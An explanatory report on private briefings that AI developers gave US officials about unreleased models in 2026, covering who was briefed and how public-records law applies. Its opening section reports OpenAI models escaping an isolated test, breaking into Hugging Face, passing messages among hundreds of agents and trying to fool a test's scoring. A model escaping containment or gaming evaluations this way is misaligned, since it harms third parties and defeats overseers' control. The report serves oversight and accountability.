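In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking abilities escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them pass. No demonstration would have revealed this, so officials depended on OpenAI to tell them.

OpenAI apparently briefed the Trump administration before its public announcement on 21 July, according to one anonymous person cited in GigaLaw's *OpenAI Says AI Software Breached Security, Hacked Tech Firm*, a digest of a press report. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that, two days after the announcement, a White House official confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed. A later Reuters article, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu posted, says the briefing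 was on "OpenAI's disclosure". Neither Reuters article specifies who briefed Kratsios or when, so this may have been a different briefing, possibly after the announcement.

There is no public account of what OpenAI told the administration, but the company's timeline limits what it could have told them. In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that an alert on 19 July led it to investigate, and that it connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. Any briefing on that connection before the announcement therefore came at most about a day earlier, when the company was still working out what had happened. Such a briefing could have been accurate and still have left out most of what came to light in the following weeks.

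#### What came out later

The public announcement also gave few details. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It added that the models had also used accounts on four other services, and that it had found a few more such cases in other evaluations.

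OpenAI's technical report revealed earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed models getting onto the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On 27 June, staff looked into an alert about a hacking evaluation and advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, responders found that models had taken over an internal software server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, a day before the models again reached the internet. The company wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

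Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, worked out much of the attack's scale. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. In July, OpenAI had emphasized that the models were trying to get the solutions. An official who heard only that explanation might have focused on strengthening isolation and missed the risk that models could corrupt the tests themselves.

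| Fact | Did OpenAI know by 21 July? | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models were involved in the break-in | Yes, from 20 July | 21 July |
| Models had reached the internet without permission in May | Yes, at least one internal team did | August |
| Models had taken over an internal server by 5 July | Yes, the responders did | August |
| Models had used an account on another company's service | Yes, from 20 July | 28 July |
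| The more capable model was never meant for release | Almost certainly | 28 July |
| About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 attacked | Probably not in this detail | 26 August |
| Agents left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website | Disputed | By early September |

The middle column shows what someone at OpenAI knew, but the people briefing officials may not have known it. OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize that the models were communicating through a message board, or what that meant. A briefer could therefore have given an honest but wrong answer to a question about earlier incidents.

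OpenAI's 21 July announcement left out several facts that at least some staff knew. The company had reasons to be cautious about publishing, since the investigation was two days old and other companies still had weaknesses to fix. Those reasons apply less to a confidential briefing, where OpenAI may have said more. But without a record of the briefing, outsiders can't tell whether officials were told what happened in May and June.

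#### What Congress asked

OpenAI evidently had not fully briefed members of Congress about the break-in. On 10 August, 29 House members sent Altman a letter asking when the company had first learned of it and when its models had first shown that they could escape (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They also asked how many similar events from the past year OpenAI had disclosed to any government body, and whether it had shared information about this incident with government agencies.

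The members asked about Astra, which Altman had planned to present to officials on 29 and 30 July. They wanted to know whether the forthcoming models came from the same family as those in the incident. On 28 July OpenAI had said that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. Its August report added that a different internal model, from Astra's family but with different later training, had broken into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Both statements can be true, but an official who knew only the first could have believed that Astra had no connection to either incident. There is no public record of whether Altman mentioned the 19 July break-in.

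In a letter of 9 September, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, asked Altman when OpenAI had found out about the posts on the German website and why it had not disclosed them. Researchers who had examined the site suggested that OpenAI knew about the posts by June and cut off its agents' access. If they are right, this is another fact that OpenAI knew but didn't publish in July. But they inferred it from outside the company.

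Blumenthal also complained that OpenAI had limited the outside investigation to one week of data. The investigators gave an account more favorable to OpenAI, saying that they received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, took no payment and found no important redactions beyond those they marked. But they confirm that they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI had defined, as Greenblatt (2026) noted in a summary. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of the affair. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not of who at OpenAI knew what or what the company told the government.

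On 4 August, hours after White House officials presented the new review framework to invited companies, OpenAI reported two more security breaches, according to Semafor. Sources told Axios that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release.

### What a good briefing can do

Briefings can still be very useful to officials who understand these limits, most obviously as an early alert. The agencies that asked for access to Mythos in April didn't need to know its exact success rate to see that it could help them strengthen their defenses before hackers had anything comparable.

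A developer can also tell government testers where to look. Its staff know which safeguards came closest to failing and which odd behavior they couldn't explain. With Fable 5, the British institute's partial success was probably the most useful finding to pass on, because other testers could have started from there. With the models that attacked Hugging Face, it would have been the behavior an internal team noticed in May. Testers with only a few weeks can't try everything, so a frank account of past failures may help them more than a polished demonstration of success.

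Anthropic promised some of this when the controls ended. It said it would give government partners earlier access to models that are significantly more capable in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also assign technical staff to work with the government's testers and quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) takes these promises as a sign that the company wants to deal with security concerns in advance and avoid further delays. The promises are voluntary, and the company will still decide what counts as significant.

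Officials can get more out of a demonstration by asking a few questions:

- How many times did you run this before the meeting, and how often did it fail?
- Can we choose the next task?
- Can a model that is already public do the same thing?
- Has this model, or one like it, ever done something you tried to prevent? Who in the company would know?

The developer may refuse to answer officials' questions or may not know the answers. Asking for written answers gives the developer a reason to check with the staff who ran the tests, and lets officials compare the answers with what they find out later.

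How much evidence officials need also depends on what they plan to do with it. Telling banks and water utilities to install overdue security updates takes little effort and is worthwhile even if the model turns out to be weaker than it looked, so one convincing demonstration can be enough. Taking a model away from hundreds of millions of people is very disruptive, so officials should first have someone independent measure what it adds to the tools attackers already have. A briefing a few weeks before release leaves time to request the updates and get the independent measurement.

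## Who is invited and who is left out

There are public accounts of 16 private briefings, or series of briefings, on unreleased models. All involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and 12 date from March to July 2026. The evidence for them varies. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds* cites one unnamed person for the 2024 demonstrations, while the best-documented briefings have statements from both the company and the officials.

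| Date | Developer and model | Recipients | Setting | Time before release | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | OpenAI, DALL-E | Lawmakers | Unknown | Never generally released | The New York Times, source unclear |
| January 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Members of Congress | Off-the-record breakfast | About 7 weeks | The New York Times, source unclear |
| Summer 2024 | OpenAI, Strawberry | National security officials | Unknown | At least 16 days | One unnamed person |
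| 30 January 2025 | OpenAI, Deep Research | Federal officials, a senator, policy thinkers | Event in a rented office | 3 days | Company announcement; people who attended |
| By early April 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Senior officials, including some at CISA and the Commerce Department | Unknown | Before the limited release of 7 April | Company officials, mostly unnamed |
| 17 April 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Wiles and Bessent | White House meeting, perhaps not a briefing | 10 days after the limited release | Statements from both sides |
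| 21 April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber | About 50 federal cyber staff | Demonstration in Washington | A week after the limited release | Axios, partly from an unnamed source |
| From about 21 April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber | Five Eyes members and US states | Unknown | After the limited release | Axios |
| 23 April 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, new cyber models | House Homeland Security Committee staff | Two classified briefings | After the limited releases | Committee aide; both companies |
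| Same week | OpenAI, probably GPT-5.4-Cyber | Other House and Senate committees; the White House | Unknown | After the limited release | Company statement |
| 7 and 8 May 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Agencies' chief information officers | Private sessions | A month after the limited release | Several unnamed people, in Washington Technology |
| 13 May 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | House Homeland Security Committee members | Closed briefing with a live demonstration | 5 weeks after the limited release | Two unnamed people |
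| Late May to June 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Several agencies | Repeated previews | Up to a month before the limited launch | Unnamed person; company statement |
| By 9 June 2026 | Anthropic, Fable 5 | Federal officials | Notices, alongside testing | Before the release | Person close to the company |
| About 21 July 2026 | OpenAI, models in the Hugging Face break-in | Administration officials, including Kratsios | Unknown | One model never meant for release | Unnamed person, in GigaLaw; White House official |
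| 29 and 30 July 2026 | OpenAI, probably Astra | Bessent, Lutnick and others | Planned meetings | About 5 weeks | Person familiar with Altman's plans |

The list is almost certainly incomplete, because outsiders learn of a meeting only if someone talks about it. Classified briefings for intelligence agencies are the most likely to be missing. It is also unclear why the list has no entries after July. The agencies had finished their review framework by the start of August, so companies may have begun showing models to officials through the formal review instead. Alternatively, reporters may have heard about fewer meetings.

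### Patterns in the audience

In 2026 the executive branch heard about new models before Congress did. Senior officials knew about Mythos before its limited release. OpenAI's staff spent about a month previewing GPT-5.6 with government agencies, including during Altman's visit to Washington in early June, according to a person cited by Schwartz and colleagues. Every known congressional briefing that year came after selected users had the model. This order makes some sense, because agencies can fix software, test a model or press a company to delay it within weeks, while Congress usually needs much longer to act. It also means that lawmakers heard about the most important models after others had made the first decisions about access.

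Working-level specialists were more likely than senior political officials to see a model run. Most of the people at OpenAI's April event handled cyber defense day to day. There is no report of Amodei demonstrating Mythos to Wiles and Bessent, who, unlike the specialists, had the power to settle Anthropic's dispute with the government. But House members also saw a live demonstration.

State governments appear in only one entry, an Axios report that OpenAI had briefed them on GPT-5.4-Cyber and was working to get them access. Axios did not name the states. There is no similar report about Mythos, although state and local bodies run many of the hospitals and water systems that Vance was worried about that spring.

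There are no known reports of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI privately briefing officials on an unreleased model, though they may have done so without it being reported. Google, Microsoft and xAI had other contact with the government, including the testing agreements with CAISI that Axios reported in May. Testers and developers presumably discuss what a model can do, so these three companies may have had less need for separate briefings.

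Meta may have had less reason to brief officials. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) contrasts Meta and Nvidia, which develop open models, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose closed models fall under the federal review. Press attention could also explain part of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic had the models that most alarmed officials in spring 2026, so reporters were already asking about their meetings. A Google briefing on a less controversial model could have gone unnoticed.

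### Closed briefings for Congress

The House Homeland Security Committee has had more documented briefings than any other committee. It began by asking Amodei, in a letter of 26 November, to testify at a public hearing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). The letter covered state-sponsored hackers' use of AI and the same technology's value for defense.

The companies then moved to send lower-level executives to testify, according to sources cited by Axios, and their leaders were to join mostly closed roundtables later. A committee spokesperson, Anna Holland, said the closed format would "allow for more substantive discussions". When Anthropic met the committee in March 2026, they talked mainly about export controls and distillation, which means training cheaper copies of a model. The committee therefore seems to have started the contact, while the companies' choice of witnesses helped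 make the discussions private.

On 23 April OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new cyber models, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported. It is unclear who asked for the briefings, though a committee aide called them "proactive engagement with these companies", which suggests that the committee did. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company regularly briefs congressional staff, and OpenAI said this was one of several briefings it had held for House and Senate committees that week.

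Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to members of the House Homeland panel on 13 May. An aide who attended called it one of the first live demonstrations for Congress, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). Members saw how the model could find software flaws and reason about them. They also asked about CISA's access, the Pentagon dispute and the risks to state and local governments. Logan Graham, from the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities, led the session with Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy.

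Several of the most relevant members missed the briefing. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* names Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, and the leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez. Ogles had a scheduling conflict and Ramirez had other commitments, so an attendance list alone would have wrongly suggested that Anthropic had excluded the two. Ogles planned a public hearing, and the committee's Democrats were asking for a classified briefing of their own.

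The committee's Republican chair, Andrew Garbarino, described a Mythos demonstration in remarks to Punchbowl News, relayed by Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026). He said Anthropic told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty accounts, "and then it went and did it". Mythos could also repair the weakness. The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) describes the target as a banking system, presumably a test one. The demonstration may have been part of the May session, but neither article dates it.

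Raw Story also says Anthropic demonstrated a model planning the kidnapping of a lawmaker, but the Punchbowl passage it quotes refers only to "one unspecified model". The demonstration more likely came from a separate April briefing on jailbroken models. Axios reports that members at that briefing saw how such tools could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Ogles said most of the presentation used technology that was "readily off the shelf", so members probably learned more about public models than about unreleased ones.

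Garbarino estimated that 95 percent of his colleagues did not understand what was happening with AI. Being on the right committee seems to strongly affect who gets a briefing, though not every member of that committee attends. Leaders of the intelligence committees have another source. Government Executive reported that Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, the vice chair and chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, heard about Mythos from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The advantage was that the NSA could use the model and did not have to rely on Anthropic's account.

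Even Sen. Mark Warner either lacked a full picture of the process or wanted one in writing. In August he and four other Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies and officials were responsible for evaluating models and deciding on restrictions. In their letter, included in his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they argued that an administration using powers delegated by Congress, such as export controls, must keep Congress "fully apprised" of what it does. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

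There is much less evidence that Congress was briefed on the models after Mythos. OpenAI's policy chief expected Altman to see lawmakers around the time of the Astra meetings in July, but no account confirms that he did.

### CISA and Mythos

In April 2026, two unnamed sources told Axios that CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, did not have Mythos Preview, although more than 40 companies and organizations did. The model finds software flaws, so it would have been very useful to CISA. The NSA was using the model, and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

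CISA had probably received a briefing. An Anthropic official had told Axios so earlier that month, and CISA declined to comment for the article about its lack of access, so the evidence for the briefing comes from Anthropic. The company had little reason to invent it, because CISA's staff could easily have contradicted the claim.

Officials could learn much more from using the model than from hearing about it. In a Senate hearing on 11 June, Warner said, citing Rudd, that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. KIRO 7, which quotes the remark, reports that an official said the testing took place through Project Glasswing. Warner's remark was brief and second-hand, and it leaves out how much access the testers gave the model at the start. Still, defenders can learn from a test like this which of their own systems to fix, and CISA could not have learned that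 about civilian networks from a briefing.

CISA's limited resources may help explain why it did not have access to the model. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". With fewer staff, CISA may have been slower to ask for the model or to arrange a secure way to use it. However, Axios wrote that it was unclear whether the turmoil at the agency played a part.

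CISA may also have had to wait for others to negotiate access. The administration had been moving influence from the agency to the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. He was among the officials trying to arrange wider access for civilian agencies. The Treasury was negotiating too.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a weaker explanation. If the dispute had determined who got the model, the NSA should have been the first agency excluded, since it is part of the department that blacklisted the company. But the dispute could have held CISA back indirectly, by making civilian agencies unsure whether they were allowed to use Anthropic's products.

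As late as mid-May, Government Executive wrote that CISA reportedly lacked full access. Less than three weeks later, the June executive order gave the agency a leading part in designing the review of the most capable cyber models.

### GPT-5.4-Cyber and the Five Eyes

OpenAI sought a much wider group of users than Anthropic did. It made a version of its model with strong safeguards more widely available and offered the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had given Mythos to roughly 50 organizations, while OpenAI aimed to reach thousands of defenders. It also judged OpenAI's model less capable of finding flaws.

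The audience on 21 April suited that plan. The roughly 50 federal employees came from across the government, including national security agencies, and most handled everyday cyber tasks. Many agencies depend on old systems that are hard to repair, so these employees were well placed to judge whether the tool would help. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told them the company hoped to work with departments on the most crucial uses and to set up ways of sharing threat information, Axios reported.

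Axios did not list the agencies, so some of the audience may have come from CISA. If so, CISA had a chance to see OpenAI's model at work the same month it lacked access to Anthropic's. Vetted customers were already using OpenAI's model. The Next Web dates its release to 23 April, two days after the event, but Axios puts the rollout in the week before the event.

Axios does not identify the Five Eyes officials whom OpenAI began briefing that week, or describe what the company showed them. The four US allies in the group may have been briefed partly because their intelligence agencies already share secrets with Washington, which would make their officials easier to vet. There is no comparable report of OpenAI briefing other close allies, such as Japan or France, on this model.

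### The September request about British testing

Five Eyes membership did not guarantee early access. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested American models before release for years, began missing out on early access to new ones.

Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had for the first time left the UK body out of a pre-release evaluation. In its announcement of the model, quoted by Stan, Anthropic described it as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners.

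The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review. The report cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the request the next day. The request is much better established than most of the briefings because people on both sides of it spoke to reporters.

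The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official gave a second reason, that "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the British institute's role in June, when it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The official may have meant only that the US government had to go first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, similarly interprets the June executive order as providing for a voluntary but exclusive American preview before any other trusted partner gets a model. Under that interpretation, the institute would have to wait if it counts as a trusted partner. But the order does not define the term,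 and in August it was still unclear whether foreign governments qualified.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, before the request came to light, so British testers could already try the public versions. But the testers would have lost the chance to report problems before the launch. Anthropic appears to have complied with the request, at least for Mythos 5.1, while OpenAI declined to comment.

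#### The reversal

The White House changed its mind within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), also citing the Telegraph, credits the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the restored access covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher describes the original request as an order, but the earlier reports say only that the White House "asked".

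*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, which is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute probably went without Mythos 5.1 for longer, since Kelly's first article came out 32 days before the Telegraph's.

The institute had no legal way to resist, because it cannot compel companies to share models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. A British law might not have been enough, because an American company could then have faced a legal demand from the British government and a contrary request from the US government.

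The request has some merit on security grounds. A model that finds flaws quickly is most dangerous to people who have not yet repaired their software, and each additional user could cause a leak. But British networks run much of the same software and need repairs too. The institute is also a small, expert user, unlike the general public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, so leaving it out probably lost developers more useful warnings than it prevented leaks.

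### Why some officials are included

Officials' responsibilities explain much of who is invited. Chief information officers run agencies' networks, Bessent watches over the banks, and the House Homeland Security Committee oversees CISA. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told reporters in May that it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access to advanced models, according to CyberScoop. But need to know does not explain why CISA lacks Mythos, and that standard would suggest briefing far more people who protect hospitals and water systems.

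Security clearance explains less about who was included. It limited which staff could attend the classified briefings on 23 April, but members of Congress do not need a clearance to receive classified information, so it cannot explain why one member saw Mythos and another did not. The demonstration on 13 May was probably unclassified anyway, since Democrats were separately asking for a classified briefing.

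Technical skill could explain who was invited to the GPT-5.4-Cyber event, but not the meetings with Wiles or most lawmakers. The British institute lost access despite being highly skilled, and politics seems to have mattered much more to both the request and its reversal. Company strategy also plays a part, most clearly in OpenAI's effort to sign up the governments it briefed. Whether a briefing serves a company's political aims is partly a question for lobbying law.

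Officials may have requested more of these briefings than the reports suggest, because journalists can often find out that a meeting took place without learning who proposed it. The Homeland Security Committee's letter to Amodei is a rare case in which the first request is public, but the committee asked for a hearing instead of a private briefing.

Developers have less control over who gets a model than they did in April, when Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now need government approval, though the White House calls participation voluntary. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership of the trusted-partner program may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". If a company is missing from such a list,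 officials may have turned it down rather than the developer.

A few kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- Dated invitations and requests would show whether the developer or the officials proposed a briefing.
- Lists of invitees who stayed away would separate exclusion from a scheduling conflict, as with the Homeland Security members in May.
- The date of CISA's first request for Mythos, and the reply, would show whether the agency was slow to ask or someone refused it.
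- Records of which other allied testing bodies received models in September would show whether the White House had singled out Britain or was holding back every foreign government.

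## Confidentiality and records

Outsiders can see the invitations, attendance lists and requests behind a briefing only if somebody kept them and a law gives the public access. The rules differ greatly among government departments, the president's closest staff and Congress. The company and the officials may also agree to keep a meeting confidential, though attendees at several of the known briefings talked to reporters anyway.

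### What participants agreed to

Press accounts mention secrecy terms for about a third of the known briefings, usually in a word or two. The January 2023 breakfast where Altman previewed GPT-4 was off the record. An off-the-record agreement normally has no legal force, and The New York Times reported the preview within five months.

"Closed-door" briefings can be even less confidential. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (2025) used the phrase for OpenAI's Washington event of 30 January 2025, but a Politico reporter attended and wrote about it. The House Homeland Security Committee's session on Mythos in May 2026 was also closed, but an aide described the demonstration to CyberScoop the same day. A second attendee said that members of both parties had focused on keeping America's lead in AI, which "basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power." Delia Ramirez, who missed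 the session, was going to get a summary from her staff.

The strictest known terms applied on 23 April 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same committee's staff classified briefings. Leaking classified information can be a crime. An aide still told Axios that the briefings had taken place and had touched on a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" copying of American models, but the classification protected what the companies said about their models.

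Axios describes OpenAI's vetting for GPT-5.4-Cyber as a check on people who wanted to use the model. It does not mention any check on people who attended OpenAI's April demonstration.

No confidentiality terms are known for the Strawberry demonstrations, the early Mythos warnings or the GPT-5.6 previews. Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* names two of the officials Altman planned to see in July but does not mention confidentiality. No one has reported that an official signed a nondisclosure agreement. Such an agreement would not by itself exempt a department's records from disclosure, because a department cannot override the public-records law by contract.

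### One briefing, three audiences

Where an official works determines how much of the material from a private briefing on an unreleased AI model a citizen could obtain. This material might include the official's notes and a copy of the company's slides, with unpublished test scores and a planned release date.

#### A Commerce Department official

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), passed in 1966, lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency, including the Commerce Department and CAISI within it. The agency must normally respond within 20 working days, though many requests take far longer. According to the federal government's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Reference Guide*, agencies don't have to create records or answer questions. If a company demonstrated a model on its own laptop and left no slides, and the official took no notes, a requester could get only the calendar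 entry and the emails that arranged the meeting.

In the imagined case, the department would probably withhold most of the slides. FOIA's fourth exemption covers "trade secrets and commercial or financial information" that is "privileged or confidential". The Supreme Court interpreted "confidential" in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each of more than 321,000 stores had redeemed in food stamps. Lower courts ordered the release because the government could not show that disclosure would cause the stores "substantial competitive harm", a test from 1974. The Supreme Court rejected the test because it is not in the law's text. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

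The Court did not decide whether the assurance of confidentiality is necessary. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute* advises agencies to look for one anyway, but says it can be implied, for instance by an agency's long practice of protecting similar information. A company could remove the doubt by getting the agency to promise confidentiality by email before the meeting. The administration's voluntary review framework may contain a general promise, but the framework is unpublished.

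The 2019 ruling probably made less difference to private briefings than to other dealings between companies and the government. Since 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington had protected information that a company gave voluntarily and did not normally publish. It applied the stricter test of competitive harm only to information that companies had to submit. Private briefings are voluntary by definition, so companies could already expect secrecy. The ruling matters more for proposals such as mandatory written reports on internal models, because companies can now claim similar protection for those.

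FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require it, as Barczewski (2024) explains in *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, an overview for Congress. But a separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, prohibits federal employees from disclosing confidential business information without legal authority. Those who do can be imprisoned for up to a year and lose their jobs. Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4* notes that the Act covers the same material as Exemption 4, so agencies can't release it. Agencies usually warn a company before they disclose its information, which gives the company time to object or go to court.

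A citizen who requests the records could still learn quite a lot. Names, dates and scheduling emails are rarely trade secrets, and the department must disclose whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected parts. It could withhold the official's opinion on whether the model's release should wait, because another exemption protects internal advice given before a decision. The slides become harder to protect once the company has published the same test scores, because it can hardly argue that it keeps them private. A request made after the model's release therefore has a better chance of obtaining the slides.

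Classified information has its own exemption. Information can be classified only if the government controls it and its disclosure would threaten national security, so a company's test scores don't become classified merely because an official has heard them. Notes on which government systems the model could break into would easily qualify. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that any records exist, and an additional law protects information about the NSA's activities. If asked whether it saw Strawberry in 2024, the NSA would therefore probably refuse to say.

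#### The president's close staff

FOIA does not cover the president's immediate staff or White House units that only advise and assist the president. The Supreme Court held this in a case about Henry Kissinger's telephone transcripts, and lower courts have applied it to the National Security Council. The government's reference guide wrongly lists the whole Executive Office of the President as exempt. *The 411 on FOIA* (National Archives, 2014) lists the Office of Science and Technology Policy among the White House offices that accept requests. Michael Kratsios runs that office, so a citizen could ask it for records of his briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, but a request for the notes of Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, would fail.

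Wiles's notes come under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes the official papers of the president, the vice president and their staffs public property and requires their preservation. The president controls access to them while in office. The public can generally request them five years after the term ends, but a departing president can restrict some categories, including trade secrets and national defense, for up to 12 years. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a citizen might get the notes of the imagined briefing in 2034 or might have to wait until 2041. Even then, the exemptions for classified and confidential business information could apply.

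The notes' survival is also less certain than usual. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and concluded that the president "need not further comply with its dictates". The executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. The next day the White House counsel told staff to continue preserving emails and work documents, but to keep text messages only if they were the sole record of a decision or contained unique information.

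Historians, press-freedom advocates and watchdog groups sued. In *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found on 20 May that the Act was probably constitutional. He also found a substantial risk that the government was no longer fully complying with it, notably for messages on personal devices and records that the president discards. His order took effect on 26 May. CBS News reported that it binds Wiles and the National Security Council, but not Trump or Vice President Vance.

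Amodei met Wiles and Treasury Secretary Bessent about Mythos on 17 April, when White House staff were following the counsel's memo instead of the Act. Vance's call with technology executives about the model took place around the time of the legal opinion, and the judge's order does not cover Vance's own records. There is no evidence that anyone destroyed notes of either conversation. But if Wiles and a colleague had discussed Amodei's visit by text, the memo would have let them delete many of the messages.

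The government appealed. It argued in October that papers created in the White House belong to Trump personally, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). NPR adds that the case could reach the Supreme Court. The appeals judges sharply questioned the government's argument, Hallas (2026) reported in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*.

Records of one meeting can fall under two laws. FOIA covers the Treasury, which Bessent runs, so a citizen could request its records of the 17 April meeting without waiting until 2034. The Treasury might withhold Bessent's notes as presidential communications or business secrets, but it would have more trouble justifying redacting the meeting's date and attendees from a calendar.

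#### A senator's office

Neither law applies to Congress. By tradition, a senator's office papers are the senator's own property, and many senators donate them to a library on terms they choose. Committee records go to the National Archives, where Senate records generally open after 20 years and House records after 30. The public might therefore see the House Homeland Security Committee's file on Mythos in about 2056, or later if the file is sensitive. Until then, the only official record available may be a line in a lobbying report, if the company had to file one.

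A citizen can sometimes obtain a senator's correspondence from an agency. For example, if a senator wrote to the Commerce Department about the imagined briefing, FOIA could cover the department's copy. Barczewski explains that this depends on whether Congress clearly intended to keep control of the document.

Congress has better access to agency records than the public does. An agency cannot use FOIA's exemptions to withhold information from either chamber or its committees, although it might have other grounds, such as executive privilege. The executive branch does not generally extend this right to individual members, but at least one appeals court has disagreed with that position. In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it reviews models. Under the executive branch's interpretation, they had no stronger right to the records than any citizen, because they wrote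 as individuals and did not control a committee.

Members of Congress also have unusual freedom to reveal what they learn. The Constitution protects them from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings, so a company has little legal recourse if a senator describes its model in a hearing. In June, Mark Warner remarked on how quickly Mythos had broken into classified systems, and the public learned more from that than it would have from most FOIA requests.

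### When several companies meet officials

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires government advisory committees to announce their meetings, normally open them to the public, and keep minutes. The Act applies to groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, so it does not cover a single company describing its product. The regulations also exclude groups that meet officials only to exchange facts or to give individual opinions.

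The Act comes closer to covering the call in which Vance and Bessent questioned several chief executives, and the work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the draft review framework, because both involved a group of outsiders. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a committee under the Act has, in large measure, an organized structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose, and gives its advice as a group. Executives who answer questions on a single call don't fit this description. If officials regularly convened the same companies and asked for joint recommendations, the Act might well apply, and the public could see the minutes.

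### Inside information

Officials at a briefing may learn information that investors could trade on. A new model can move share prices, as DeepSeek's did in January 2025, and so can a delay or a failed safety test. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, and all the company's known briefings took place before then. But someone could still have used information from those briefings to trade shares in other companies, such as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, or cybersecurity firms whose products Mythos might have made less useful.

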